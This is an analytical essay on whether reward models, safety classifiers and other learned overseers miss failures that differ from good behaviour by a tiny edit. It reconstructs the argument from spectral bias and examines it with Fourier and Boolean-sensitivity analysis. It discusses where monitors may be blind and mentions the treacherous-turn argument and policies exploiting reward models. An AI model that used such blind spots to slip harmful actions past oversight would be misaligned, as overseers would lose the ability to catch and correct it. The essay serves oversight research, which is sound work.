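# Input-space and representation-space sharpness in arguments about overseer blind spots

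## The argument that smooth overseers miss sharp failures

An *overseer* is a learned model that scores or classifies the output of another model. Examples include a reward model, which grades a language model's answers during training; a safety classifier that blocks harmful answers; a probe that checks a model's internal activity for signs of some property; and a language model acting as a judge. All of these are neural networks, which tend to learn smooth patterns before abrupt ones. This raises the concern that an overseer might miss a failure that depends on a single word or digit, because the right verdict changes too abruptly for the network to have learned it.

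Whether the correct verdict changes abruptly depends on how the distance between two texts is measured, and there are several ways to measure it. The verdict has *input-space sharpness* where it changes a lot for a small change in the text or in the network's input embeddings. It has *representation-space sharpness* where it changes a lot for a small change in the vectors that the network computes in later layers. The same edit can be sharp by one of these measures and gradual by the other.

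Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy a server but keep every backup, and the agent passes an instruction to a second program. An overseer should approve "Do not delete the backups" and reject "Delete the backups". Two texts that differ by one small edit but deserve different verdicts form a *minimal pair*.

### What a reward model receives

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If each word in the example is one token, the bad instruction has three tokens and the good one has five. The network then replaces each token with its *token embedding*, a vector from a table with one row for each token on the list. "Delete" therefore enters the network as the same vector in both instructions, regardless of the words before it.

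Each layer of the network then updates the vector at every position with information from other positions, so after a few layers the vector at "delete" can depend on whether "not" came before it. The vectors at these later layers are the text's *representation*. In most current language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text.

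A reward model takes its score from there. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, describe a reward model as "essentially a language model with a linear head". That head is the *read-out*, the part of an overseer that turns a representation into a score. If h(x) is the representation of text x, the score is

r(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where the vector w and the number b come from training. In the five reward models that Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined, h(x) is the final-layer vector at the last token, leaving out any filler tokens. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) likewise gives final-layer features of a pretrained model as the typical input.

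The training data are pairs of responses, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. The dataset that Revel and colleagues analysed holds 160,800 such pairs. Training pushes r(chosen) above r(rejected), usually by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

For the two instructions about backups, the gap between the scores is w · (h(good) − h(bad)), which doesn't include the number of words that differ. A linear read-out can easily tell the instructions apart if the pretrained layers put them far apart in a direction that w can pick out. But if the layers put them very close together, no w of moderate size can tell them apart.

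Much of h comes from pretraining, before any comparisons are collected, and this may affect the scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that on one prompt, all ten reward models tested gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. The paper describes this as a possible effect of the pretrained base model and says it needs more study.

### The argument in four premises

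No one seems to have published the blind-spot argument about overseers in full, so what follows is a reconstruction. The argument uses *frequency* as in signal processing, to mean how fast a function's output oscillates as its input changes.

1. Neural networks learn low-frequency functions first.
2. Some severe failures differ from good behaviour by a tiny edit.
3. The correct verdict is therefore a high-frequency function, since it flips between neighbouring texts.
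4. So the overseer will not learn it, and will give the failure and its harmless neighbour nearly the same score.

The argument starts from the finding that neural networks have a *spectral bias*, which *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2019) describes as a bias towards functions "that vary globally without local fluctuations". Published arguments have used this finding to support a safety claim, though about a different danger. According to AISafety.info's *What are inductive biases*, if a behaviour is high-frequency, one can have some confidence that networks "will fail to learn it by default". The page's example is Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's argument that a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well throughout training and then changes course, is unlikely because such a switch is a high-frequency behaviour.

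The inference is reassuring there, but it becomes a warning when applied to overseers. The reassurance does not cancel the warning, because a network that cannot learn sharp functions can still produce sharp failures. An agent can drop "do not" from an instruction through an ordinary slip, without having learned a sharp function. The overseer, however, has to respond differently to the instruction with and without those words.

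A comment under the AISafety.info page objects that frequency is a low-level notion, and that nobody has shown how to build a high-level concept out of low-frequency parts and then check whether the result is low-frequency. The commenter therefore finds the argument about deception too vague, and adds that rival claims about which goals are "simple" are about as hand-wavy. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to the argument about overseers. Little alignment writing addresses this problem. The Alignment Forum's topic page on the subject, Morpheus's *Spectral Bias (ML)*, was a stub with a single post under it as of its last update in March 2024.

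Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) make a similar but more careful argument about agents in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They prove that, for a family of linear control problems, the map from a task to its best controller is in many cases steeper when the controller must also withstand worst-case disturbances. They measure steepness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Earlier theory links steeper maps to harder generalisation. Their experiments, which include a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent for customer-relations work, are consistent with this. Imitating a safe teacher was about as easy as imitating an unsafe one on the training tasks, but considerably harder to generalise to new tasks.

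Steepness has a definite meaning in that proof because the coordinates are fixed. A task is a matrix of reward weights, and the distance between two tasks is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Slutzky and colleagues also suggest getting around the problem by learning representations of tasks and safety characteristics that make the relation between the two simpler. That could work only if steepness depends on how one describes the task. The blind-spot argument about overseers has no counterpart to the matrix, so it gives no units in which the edit from "do not delete the backups" to "delete the backups" is tiny.

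### Learning late and never learning

Even if networks learn smooth functions first, that does not imply the overseer will fail to learn a sharp verdict. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) studied image classifiers and found that the accurate ones had learned functions that are high-frequency between classes and low-frequency within each class. So networks do learn sharp boundaries, given enough training on examples from both sides.

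The argument still holds if overseers stop short of that point, for example because their training data contain few minimal pairs. The bias towards simple functions gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) conjecture that this bias may lead a language model trained on flawed human feedback to correct some of the errors in it, because the behaviour that people intended is the simplest fit to the data. Errors that follow a pattern, such as a habit of rewarding agreement with the user, are also simple, so the model learns them.

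Suppose an overseer's training data contain a thousand approved instructions about backups and one rejected instruction, "delete the backups". A smooth fit will ignore that one rejection, as it would a labelling mistake, only if the rejected instruction lies close to the approved ones, so the outcome again depends on distance.

### Where the premises come apart

Premise 1, the finding that networks learn low-frequency functions first, is about frequency in the coordinates the network receives. Premise 2, the observation that some failures are a tiny edit away from good behaviour, is about edits to the text. Premise 3, the claim that the correct verdict is high-frequency, therefore follows only if a small edit to the text is also a small move in the coordinates the network receives.

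For some networks, the sharpness is plainly in the inputs. *Spectral bias in physics-informed and operator learning* (2026) discusses networks that solve the equations of physics. The usual inputs to such a network are a place and a time, and a shock front is a large change in the solution over a short distance in those inputs. According to the paper, the network captures the smooth large-scale structure early, while sharp gradients and thin boundary layers remain poorly resolved, as premise 1 would lead us to expect.

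In text, the number of changed tokens doesn't determine how far the representation moves, even at the embedding layer. Replacing "delete" with "erase" or with "restore" changes one token in both cases. Each replacement swaps one embedding vector for another, and the size of that change depends on the rows of the embedding table. Later layers that mix in context can then stretch or shrink the difference.

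A one-dimensional example makes the condition more exact. Suppose texts lay along a line and the correct verdict jumped from "reject" to "approve" at a single point. This jump is a sum of waves of every frequency, and the low-frequency waves have the largest amplitudes. A network that has learned only the waves up to K cycles per unit of distance approximates the jump with a ramp roughly 1/K wide. It still gives the right verdict on texts well outside the ramp, but it gives nearly the same score to two texts on opposite sides of the jump if they are less than about 1/K apart.

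So the argument, properly stated, predicts a blurred boundary, which is a problem only for minimal pairs that are close together relative to the width of the blur. Both the distance between the pair and the width of the blur are measured in the coordinates in which the network learns, so we can't infer either from the fact that the two instructions about backups differ by two words. The instructions might be much farther apart than the blur is wide, which would make the overseer's job easy, or the network's early layers might have moved them close together, which would make it harder than the word count suggests.

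### Other reasons for the same miss

An overseer could also approve "delete the backups" for reasons unrelated to smoothness. An agent trained against a reward model drifts towards texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* gives this shift as the main reason a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret, meaning a large shortfall from the best achievable reward.

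Two preprints claim impossibility results that don't rely on what networks learn first. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) derives an upper limit on the performance of learned safety gates from the overlap between the distributions of safe and unsafe cases. Its formal results cover yes-or-no gates on changes to a system's parameters and, by the paper's own account, do not strictly apply to continuous reward scores. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) argues that any reliable detector of catastrophic failures in a sufficiently expressive network must be as expressive as that network, and therefore have catastrophic failures of its own. The paper concludes from the same reasoning that AI safety research is impossible, so its assumptions deserve close scrutiny.

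A single minimal pair that the overseer misses is weak evidence for the blind-spot argument. The evidence would be stronger if, across many pairs with text edits of the same size, the overseer erred more often on pairs that lie closer together in a stated coordinate system.

### The candidate coordinates

Four coordinate systems could play that part.

- *Token space* is the set of token sequences, and distance in it is the number of tokens changed. This is the measure behind the phrase "a tiny edit". Even here the count depends on a convention. The two instructions about backups are two insertions apart, but a comparison position by position finds a mismatch in all five places, because the insertions push every later word along.
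- *Token-embedding space* holds the vectors from the embedding table, before any mixing of context. It is what the first layer receives, so it is the natural choice for an overseer whose every layer changes in training.
- *Representation space* holds the later-layer vectors that the read-out receives. If the layers below stay frozen, as they do under a typical probe, these vectors are the only input that the trained part has. There is some direct evidence that verdicts depend on directions in this space. When Fein and colleagues removed from h the direction that separates wordy answers from concise ones, the reward models' bias about length shrank, although their biases about flattery and writing style resisted the same treatment.
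- The overseer's own *kernel* is a function that gives how much training on one text changes the score of another, and the term "spectral bias" itself comes, as *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) recounts, from the decomposition of such kernels.

Two inputs can be close in input space but far apart in representation space. "Delete the backups" is only a few edits from "do not delete the backups", but the two may be close or far apart in the final layer of a given model. In which space does the sharpness of a failure predict that an overseer will miss it?

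## What the spectral-bias results prove, and in which coordinates

A function's frequency is defined with respect to some input. Most work on spectral bias uses simple inputs, such as a position along a line or the brightness of each pixel in a small image, and networks that start from random weights. An overseer built on a pretrained language model has more complex inputs and starts mostly from pretrained weights. This matters because the results depend heavily on the coordinates. Some of the best evidence for that is in the paper by Rahaman and colleagues, from which the blind-spot argument takes its first premise.

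### Functions as sums of waves

Fourier analysis represents a function as a sum of waves, each with a frequency and an amplitude (the size of its contribution). A function that changes slowly consists mostly of low-frequency waves, while one with abrupt changes also needs high-frequency waves.

With one input, a wave's frequency is the number of cycles per unit of that input, so it depends on the unit. For example, 100 cycles per metre is one cycle per centimetre. With many inputs, the frequency is a vector k and the wave is sin(k · x). This wave oscillates fastest along k and is constant in any direction at right angles to k, so a function can be sharp in one direction and flat in others. A claim that a verdict on text is "high-frequency" is therefore incomplete without a unit of distance and a direction.

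### Low frequencies first

In their first experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to fit a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units (a ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise). It trained on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten runs. When all the waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted the low frequencies first. It still did so when the amplitudes increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that leaving out the fastest wave added a hundred times as much squared error as leaving out the slowest.

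In a second experiment, they nudged a trained network's parameters in random directions. This damaged the high-frequency parts of its output much more than the low-frequency parts, which suggests that high frequencies need many parameters to be finely tuned to one another.

Rahaman and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. They prove that, for a network with d inputs, the amplitude of the network's function at frequency k falls off as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but can fall as slowly as 1/k² in the few directions perpendicular to the boundaries between regions. A network with many inputs can therefore still change quite sharply in those few directions. Their bound on the amplitudes also grows with the network's Lipschitz constant, and the size of the weights limits that constant. Gradient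 descent increases the weights only gradually, so the network learns high frequencies late. In the experiments, the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies.

*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the same low-to-high order that name and proves a version of it for networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, one input and small weights. Given two frequencies that the network has not yet fitted, the lower one produces the larger gradient for nearly every setting of the weights, and the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the weights get smaller.

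A review, *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), gives the reason. For a hidden unit with input weight w, the relevant term at frequency k contains the factor exp(−|πk/2w|), which is tiny when k is large compared with w. The factor depends only on the ratio k/w, so the units of the input matter here too. Multiplying every input by ten has the same effect on the unit as multiplying w by ten, and makes waves that were practically out of reach much easier to learn. The network is therefore slow to learn waves that are high in frequency relative to its weights and the scale of its inputs.

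According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), smooth activation functions such as tanh strengthen spectral bias, while the kinks in ReLU weaken it.

### Digits with noisy labels

To test the bias on real data, Rahaman and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, each represented as a vector x of 784 pixel values. They took two classes of digit, labelled them 0 and 1, and added noise of the form β sin(k‖x‖) to the labels, where ‖x‖ is the length of the pixel vector. They trained the network on the noisy labels and evaluated it on separate images with clean labels.

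Low-frequency noise raised the network's error on clean labels, and raised it more as the noise amplitude β grew. High-frequency noise had little effect on the lowest error the network reached. The network learned the digits first, so its error on clean labels dipped early in training, then rose as the network fit the noise.

An overseer that stopped training at the dip would likewise ignore a real but rapidly alternating distinction, which is the concern behind the blind-spot argument. But the noise in this experiment varies rapidly with the length of the pixel vector. It depends only on that length, so two images that look nothing alike can receive the same noise, while two that look almost identical can receive different noise.

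### Image frequency and response frequency

Xu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "frequency" in work on images. *Image frequency* is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to its neighbours. *Response frequency* is how fast a network's output changes as the pixel values change. A photograph of a picket fence contains high image frequencies, but a classifier's response to it can still be smooth if small changes to the pixels don't change the label. The frequency principle concerns response frequency. Xu and colleagues illustrate high response frequency with adversarial examples, in which a small change to an image causes a large change in the output.

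The textual counterpart of image frequency would be how quickly the wording changes from one token to the next, which is unrelated to how sharply the verdict depends on the wording. The two are easy to confuse, partly because they coincide in some tasks. If a network receives a pixel's location and returns its colour, the function it learns is the image. Recent work on classifiers also uses image frequency to measure simplicity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) splits images into low, middle and high bands and defines a model's simplicity bias as the proportion of its sensitivity that falls in the low band. This measures which image features the classifier uses, but doesn't test whether it first learned responses that vary slowly with the input.

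A full Fourier transform over 784 inputs is too expensive to compute, so Xu and colleagues used two shortcuts. One was to look only along the direction in which the images vary most. The other was to split the labels. They defined the low-frequency part of an image's label as a weighted average of the labels of all the images, where image j counts towards the average for image i with weight

exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2δ),

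so that nearby images count most. The high-frequency part is whatever remains. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the networks fitted the low-frequency part much faster. The networks included VGG16, a large image classifier, which they trained from scratch.

The weighting depends on the coordinates because it uses |xᵢ − xⱼ|, the distance between the images' pixel values. If we measured distance in another space, each image would have different neighbours, and the same labels would split differently into a smooth part and a sharp part.

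Xu and colleagues also give an example of failure, the *parity function*, which multiplies together a list of inputs, each +1 or −1, so that flipping any one of them reverses the answer. They trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible lists of ten inputs, and its output over all the lists was wrong at almost every frequency. They attribute this to *aliasing*, in which a few samples of a fast wave can look just like samples of a slow one, and the network learns the slow one first. An overseer with few minimal pairs in its training data could go wrong in the same way. However, parity is sharp only in those ten inputs, and the task would be trivial if an eleventh input carried the product.

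### The same signal on a flower-shaped curve

Real data rarely fill the whole input space. Images of digits, for instance, occupy a small and presumably curved part of the space of all possible pixel values. Such a surface is called a *manifold*. Rahaman and colleagues tested how a manifold's shape affects learning by placing the same signal on different curves.

Each data point has a hidden coordinate z between 0 and 1, and the correct output depends only on z. The network doesn't receive z. It receives a point in the plane,

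γ_L(z) = R_L(z) · (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), where R_L(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz).

For L = 0 the curve is a circle. For larger L the radius grows and shrinks L times around the curve, making a flower with L petals. The signal as a function of z is the same for every L, so only the positions of the points in the plane change.

The signal was again a sum of ten waves, now with frequencies from 20 to 200, and the network trained on 1,000 points. When the inputs lay on a circle, the network learned the low frequencies first, as usual. On curves with more petals, it fitted the high frequencies sooner and its error fell faster.

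A version with yes-or-no answers is closer to an overseer's task. The network had to predict whether a single wave, with a frequency between 50 and 400, was above a threshold. For a given wave, the network was more accurate when the curve had more petals. At frequency 200, the correct answer flips 400 times along the curve, and with 20 petals the network got nearly all the points right.

To see why, suppose the network's function on the plane contains a wave with frequency vector k. As z increases, the data point moves through the plane, and the phase of the wave at that point, k · γ(z), changes as it moves. The rate of change is the frequency that the wave has along the curve:

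l = J k.

J is the *Jacobian* of γ, the table of rates at which the plane coordinates change with z. With one hidden coordinate and two plane coordinates, it is a row of two numbers. The frequency on the data equals the frequency in the input space multiplied by how fast the data move in the wave's direction as z changes. If the data move fast in that direction, a low-frequency wave in the input space has a high frequency on the data.

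The size of the effect follows from the formula for the curve. The point moves at speed 2π on the circle and at 2π√(1 + L²/4) on the steep sides of the petals, which is about ten times as fast for 20 petals. There, a wave in the plane can match the signal with about a tenth of the frequency it would need on the circle. At the tips of the petals and in the notches between them, the speed is between half and one and a half times the circle's, so the network gets little or no help.

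The relation l = J k is purely local, and Rahaman and colleagues derive it with an approximation that holds at high frequencies. It also leaves out a difficulty that folding creates. Points with quite different values of z end up near each other on neighbouring petals, and the network has to distinguish them. With enough petals, this would presumably make the function harder to learn.

The researchers repeated the yes-or-no task with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each point the most common label among the training points around it. Adding petals did not reliably help these classifiers, so the benefit depends on the learner as well as on the curve. The researchers also trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were almost perfect on a curve with 20 petals, but they disagreed widely elsewhere in the plane. Similarly, an overseer could judge sharp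 distinctions well on texts like its training data but unpredictably on others.

Some evidence suggests that the effect carries over to realistic data. Rahaman and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each MNIST image to 64 numbers and then reconstructs it. They assigned random labels to the reconstructions, and also to uniformly random points on a flat 64-dimensional sheet in the same pixel space. Random labels contain all frequencies equally, so neither target was smoother than the other. A network fitted the labels more easily on the reconstructed digits. This is weaker evidence than the petal experiment, because the digits and the random points differ in more than curvature.

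In an overseer, the pretrained layers play the role of γ. If an edit moves the representation far enough, a slowly varying read-out can reverse its verdict. The relation l = J k doesn't apply literally, because an edit to a text is a jump and has no speed. But the petals show that a sharp target doesn't always require a sharp network function.

### Fourier features as a change of coordinates

In the flower experiment the researchers changed the coordinates to study learning. In computer graphics, people change them to make networks work better. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, considered networks that receive the location of a pixel and return its colour. With plain coordinates the resulting pictures are blurry. Their remedy is to replace each location v with a list of waves before it enters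 the network:

γ(v) = [a₁ cos(2πb₁ · v), a₁ sin(2πb₁ · v), …, a_m cos(2πb_m · v), a_m sin(2πb_m · v)].

With these inputs the same kind of network reproduces fine detail.

With a single wave of amplitude 1 and frequency b, the mapping places points from a line onto a circle. Two points 0.001 apart on the line land 0.006 apart on the circle when b = 1, and 0.62 apart when b = 100. However, two points 0.01 apart land on the same spot when b = 100, because the wave has gone through a full cycle. The mapping therefore needs several frequencies.

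Lazzari and Liu (2023), in *Understanding the Spectral Bias of Coordinate Based MLPs Via Training Dynamics*, suggest viewing such an encoding as turning the target into a lower-frequency function. In their experiments on 512-by-512-pixel images, plain coordinates left many pixels in the same linear region of the network, so one linear function had to fit all their colours. With a high-frequency encoding, each pixel had its own region.

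Coordinates that make real sharp distinctions easy to learn also make spurious ones easy to learn. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points from a one-dimensional signal while varying how much weight the encoding gave to fast waves. More weight on fast waves always reduced the training error, but the error on new points was lowest at an intermediate weight and grew beyond it as the networks overfitted. An overseer whose representation spread every pair of similar texts far apart might therefore generalise badly.

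A change of coordinates can even reverse the order of learning. Suppose we train only a linear read-out on these wave features, using gradient descent on squared error and evenly spaced data. The read-out learns the wave of frequency b_j at a rate proportional to a_j², where a_j is that wave's amplitude in the features. The rate doesn't otherwise depend on frequency, so if the encoding gives the highest-frequency wave the largest amplitude, the read-out learns that wave first.

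The encoding can also be learned during training. *How Learnable Grids Recover Fine Detail in Low Dimensions* (2025) analyses learned grids of values, which are closer than fixed encodings to a language model's embedding table.

### What the theorems cover

The theorem by Rahaman and colleagues on the frequencies in a ReLU network's function covers any width and depth. It describes the functions that such networks compute, and implies an order of learning only when combined with the further argument about slowly growing weights. The theorem by Xu and colleagues directly addresses the order of learning, but only for networks with one input and one hidden layer. They cite later work by Luo and others that extends the analysis to deeper networks with many inputs. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), an early statement of the frequency principle, limited it to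 functions in which low frequencies dominate.

Another group of proofs uses kernels. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, the first covered very wide two-layer networks with uniformly distributed inputs, and later ones allowed other distributions. In the standard version of this theory, the layers are so wide and the training steps so small that the kernel never changes during training. The overview *Spectral methods* (2026) accordingly says that kernels explain spectral bias "for certain situations".

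None of these results covers token sequences. There is no text halfway between "delete the backups" and "keep the backups", so a wave that varies smoothly from one to the other isn't defined in token space. Token embeddings supply continuous coordinates, and one could try to apply the theorems there for an overseer trained from scratch. But the embedding table contains only a finite set of vectors, and the theorems don't limit how far apart two of them can be.

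Theorems that assume small random initial weights don't apply to a reward model initialized from a pretrained language model, because its weights already encode many distinctions, some of them sharp. Fine-tuning may or may not learn low frequencies in embedding space before high ones. A new linear read-out does start from scratch, but it operates in the coordinates of the representation.

The severity of the bias may not carry over either. Tancik and colleagues point out that their networks receive inputs packed densely into two or three dimensions, whereas machine learning more often deals with sparse points in many dimensions. The complete failure to learn high frequencies occurs in the dense case. Lazzari and Liu declined to make strong claims about classification, where they considered spectral bias largely unexplored. A safety classifier for text has sparse, high-dimensional inputs,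 so the blurry pictures are poor evidence of how much it will miss.

### Networks that learn their own coordinates

Recent work comes closer to the networks people use in practice, whose internal features and kernels change during training. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) summarises observations that trained networks still favour smooth and simple directions, but that their features also come to align with the task. If so, an overseer whose every layer is trained may gradually rearrange its representation until a sharp distinction in the text becomes easy to learn, provided that doing so helps it fit the training data.

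*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) studies simple networks of unlimited width and depth, with starting weights tuned so that information about the input survives through all the layers. It proves that, in such a network, the kernel for two inputs is exactly proportional to the similarity between their final-layer vectors. Training on one example therefore affects another to the extent that the network already represents the two alike. The proof assumes that the kernel stays fixed, so it doesn't extend to networks that learn features.

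Evidence also suggests that the bias depends partly on network design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 tabular datasets, in which a small change to one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but letting the networks learn their activation functions closed the gap. The best results came from learning a separate function for each input column and applying it before the rest of the network, which is another change of coordinates. Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the architecture and isn't an inevitable effect of gradient descent. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) instead attributes it to architecture, initial weights and gradient descent together.

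A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, begins with an embedding table, which resembles Teney and colleagues' learned input functions. They ask whether transformers owe their flexibility to this table, with the bias towards simplicity acting only after "an initial mapping of arbitrary complexity". They don't test the idea, and the table would help less with negation, since only the later layers can combine "not" with the word it reverses.

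*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) describes average sensitivity, which is how much the output is expected to change when one token changes, as a key measure of simplicity in theoretical work on transformers. This work has largely set aside waves in continuous inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights are biased towards functions with low sensitivity. Its theory predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn FIRST, a function that depends only on the first symbol of the input. In the paper's own experiments, however, trained transformers learned FIRST at practical input lengths.

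## Measuring sharpness by counting changed tokens

The theorems on spectral bias assume inputs that vary continuously, but token sequences are discrete. For sequences, computer scientists replace distance with the number of changed positions, and frequency with the number of positions a function must read together.

In the simplest version, a text is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1. A bit might record whether the word "not" appears at a certain place. The *Hamming distance* between two such strings is the number of bits on which they differ. A verdict is a function f that returns +1 (approve) or −1 (reject) for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings.

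### Average sensitivity and degree

The *sensitivity* of f at a string is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the verdict. The *average sensitivity* of f, written as(f), is the mean sensitivity over all 2ⁿ strings. It ranges from 0, when the verdict never changes, to n. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue of smoothness.

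The counterpart of a wave is a product of bits. For a set S of positions, let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits of x at those positions. This product changes sign whenever one bit in S flips, and it depends on no other position. Any verdict is a weighted sum of such products:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S χ_S(x).

The *Fourier degree* of a term is |S|, the number of positions that one has to read jointly to evaluate it. For a verdict with values ±1, the squared weights c_S² add up to 1, so each one is that term's share of the function. *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019) gives the link between the two measures:

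as(f) = Σ_S |S| c_S².

Average sensitivity is therefore the average degree of the terms, weighted by their shares. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, regard a bias towards low sensitivity as the sequence version of spectral bias for this reason.

### Parity, a negation and a rare failure

Flipping any one bit changes the parity of n bits, so the parity function has average sensitivity n. All of its Fourier weight is on the single term of degree n. An overseer would have to compute parity if the right verdict depended on whether a text had an even or odd number of commas.

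A negated instruction is much simpler. One bit gives the content (+1 for "keep the backups", −1 for "delete the backups"), and another is −1 if "not" is present and +1 if it is absent. The correct verdict is the product of the two bits, which is their *exclusive-or*. "Delete" without "not" and "keep" with "not" both give −1, and the other two combinations give +1. Flipping either bit reverses the verdict and flipping anything else does nothing, so the average sensitivity is 2 regardless of the text's length. All of the weight is at degree 2.

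The third example is a failure that needs several conditions at once. Suppose an agent's command is harmful only if it runs on the live server, no other copy of the data exists, the disk has no recovery tool, and so on through k conditions. The verdict is "reject" when all k hold and "approve" otherwise, which makes it an AND of k bits. A flip matters in just two situations. If all k conditions hold, which is true of one string in 2^k, flipping any of the k bits rescues the command. If exactly one condition is missing, which is true of k strings in 2^k, flipping that one bit makes the command harmful. The average sensitivity is therefore

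(k + k) / 2^k = k · 2^(1−k).

For k = 10 this is about 0.02, a hundredth of the value for the negation.

However, the AND looks quite different without its constant part. For k = 10, the degree-0 term, which amounts to "always approve", has 99.6% of the weight. The remaining 0.4% is spread evenly over the 1,023 possible products of the ten conditions, whose average degree is almost exactly 5, or about k/2 in general. So the part of the AND that distinguishes harmful commands from harmless ones has a higher average degree than the exclusive-or, even though the AND's average sensitivity is far lower.

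*Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) compares the spectra of the AND and the parity of three bits. The AND of three bits is true on one input in eight, which isn't yet rare. Its constant term has 56% of the spectral weight, and its average sensitivity is 0.75, compared with 3 for parity.

### One edit can flip almost any verdict

Unless every string deserves the same verdict, there are two strings that differ by one bit and deserve different verdicts. If you turn a string that should be approved into one that should be rejected, one bit at a time, the correct verdict must flip at some step. The strings just before and after that step are such a pair.

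This weakens the blind-spot argument, whose second premise is that some severe failures are a tiny edit away from good behaviour. In token space, a tiny edit can cross nearly every distinction an overseer could draw, including the simplest. For example, a verdict that depends only on the first bit flips with one edit and has an average sensitivity of 1. A minimal pair therefore can't establish the third premise, that the correct verdict is a high-frequency function. That would require single edits to flip the verdict at many positions and in many texts.

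The majority function shows how uneven sensitivity can be. It approves a string if more than half of its bits are +1. With 100 bits, a single flip can change the result only if exactly 50 or 51 bits are +1, which is true of about 16% of strings. In those strings, about half of the bits would each change the result if flipped. Averaged over all strings, the number of such bits is about 8.

The average also depends on which texts we average over. The standard definition weights all bit strings equally, but real text doesn't resemble uniformly random bits. Suppose an agent's transcript contains 50 instructions like the one about backups, and the overseer should reject the transcript if any of them is harmful. Over uniformly random bits, nearly every transcript contains many harmful instructions, so a single flip almost never changes the verdict and the average sensitivity is practically zero.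 But if all 50 instructions are acceptable, the transcript has 100 positions where one flip makes it unacceptable. An overseer would mostly see transcripts of this second kind, and we can learn little about them from a theorem about uniform strings.

### Rare is different from high-frequency

The AND of ten conditions is hard for a reason unrelated to frequency. An overseer that approves everything is right on 1,023 of 1,024 strings. A training set of 10,000 random strings would contain about ten failures, so ignoring all of them would barely raise training error. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* cites a theorem by Friedgut that a function with low average sensitivity must be close to one that depends on only a few positions. For our AND, "always approve" is already such a function, close on average but wrong on every failure.

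More examples of the failure would make the AND easy to learn. If half the training strings were failures, each condition would hold in all of the failures and in about half of the rest, so each would be informative by itself. A linear rule that counts the conditions that hold and rejects the string if the total reaches ten would then be enough.

No linear rule computes the exclusive-or, however many examples there are. For any linear score s of the two bits,

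s(keep) + s(not delete) = s(delete) + s(not keep),

because each side contains both contents once and "not" once. The two instructions on the left deserve approval and the two on the right deserve rejection, so they can't all fall on the correct sides of a threshold. The overseer has to compute the product of the bits somewhere before the linear read-out, or receive a representation in which this has already happened.

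Rarity can still affect whether an overseer learns negation. If "not" occurs in half of the training texts, a rule that reads only the content word is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. If "not" occurs in 1% of them, the same rule is right 99% of the time. Sensitivity is 2 in both cases. An overseer that has learned only the content word from the second dataset has a blind spot for negation. This blind spot comes from the rarity of "not" in the data, so the natural remedy would be to add negated examples.

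Noise in the inputs also affects the two kinds of function differently. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers trained on strings with some bits flipped at random but labeled using the clean strings. On average, for random functions of a few bits, the best prediction from the noisy strings has lower sensitivity than the true function. In tests on 3,200 random functions, transformers tended to recover the true function less well as this gap grew.

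Our examples show how such a gap can arise. Suppose noise flips each bit with probability 0.1. If all ten conditions appear to hold, they really do with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the most accurate rule still predicts "approve" and never predicts the rare failure. For the exclusive-or, the product of the two noisy bits is right 82% of the time and is still the best prediction, so the most accurate rule keeps the negation.

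### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

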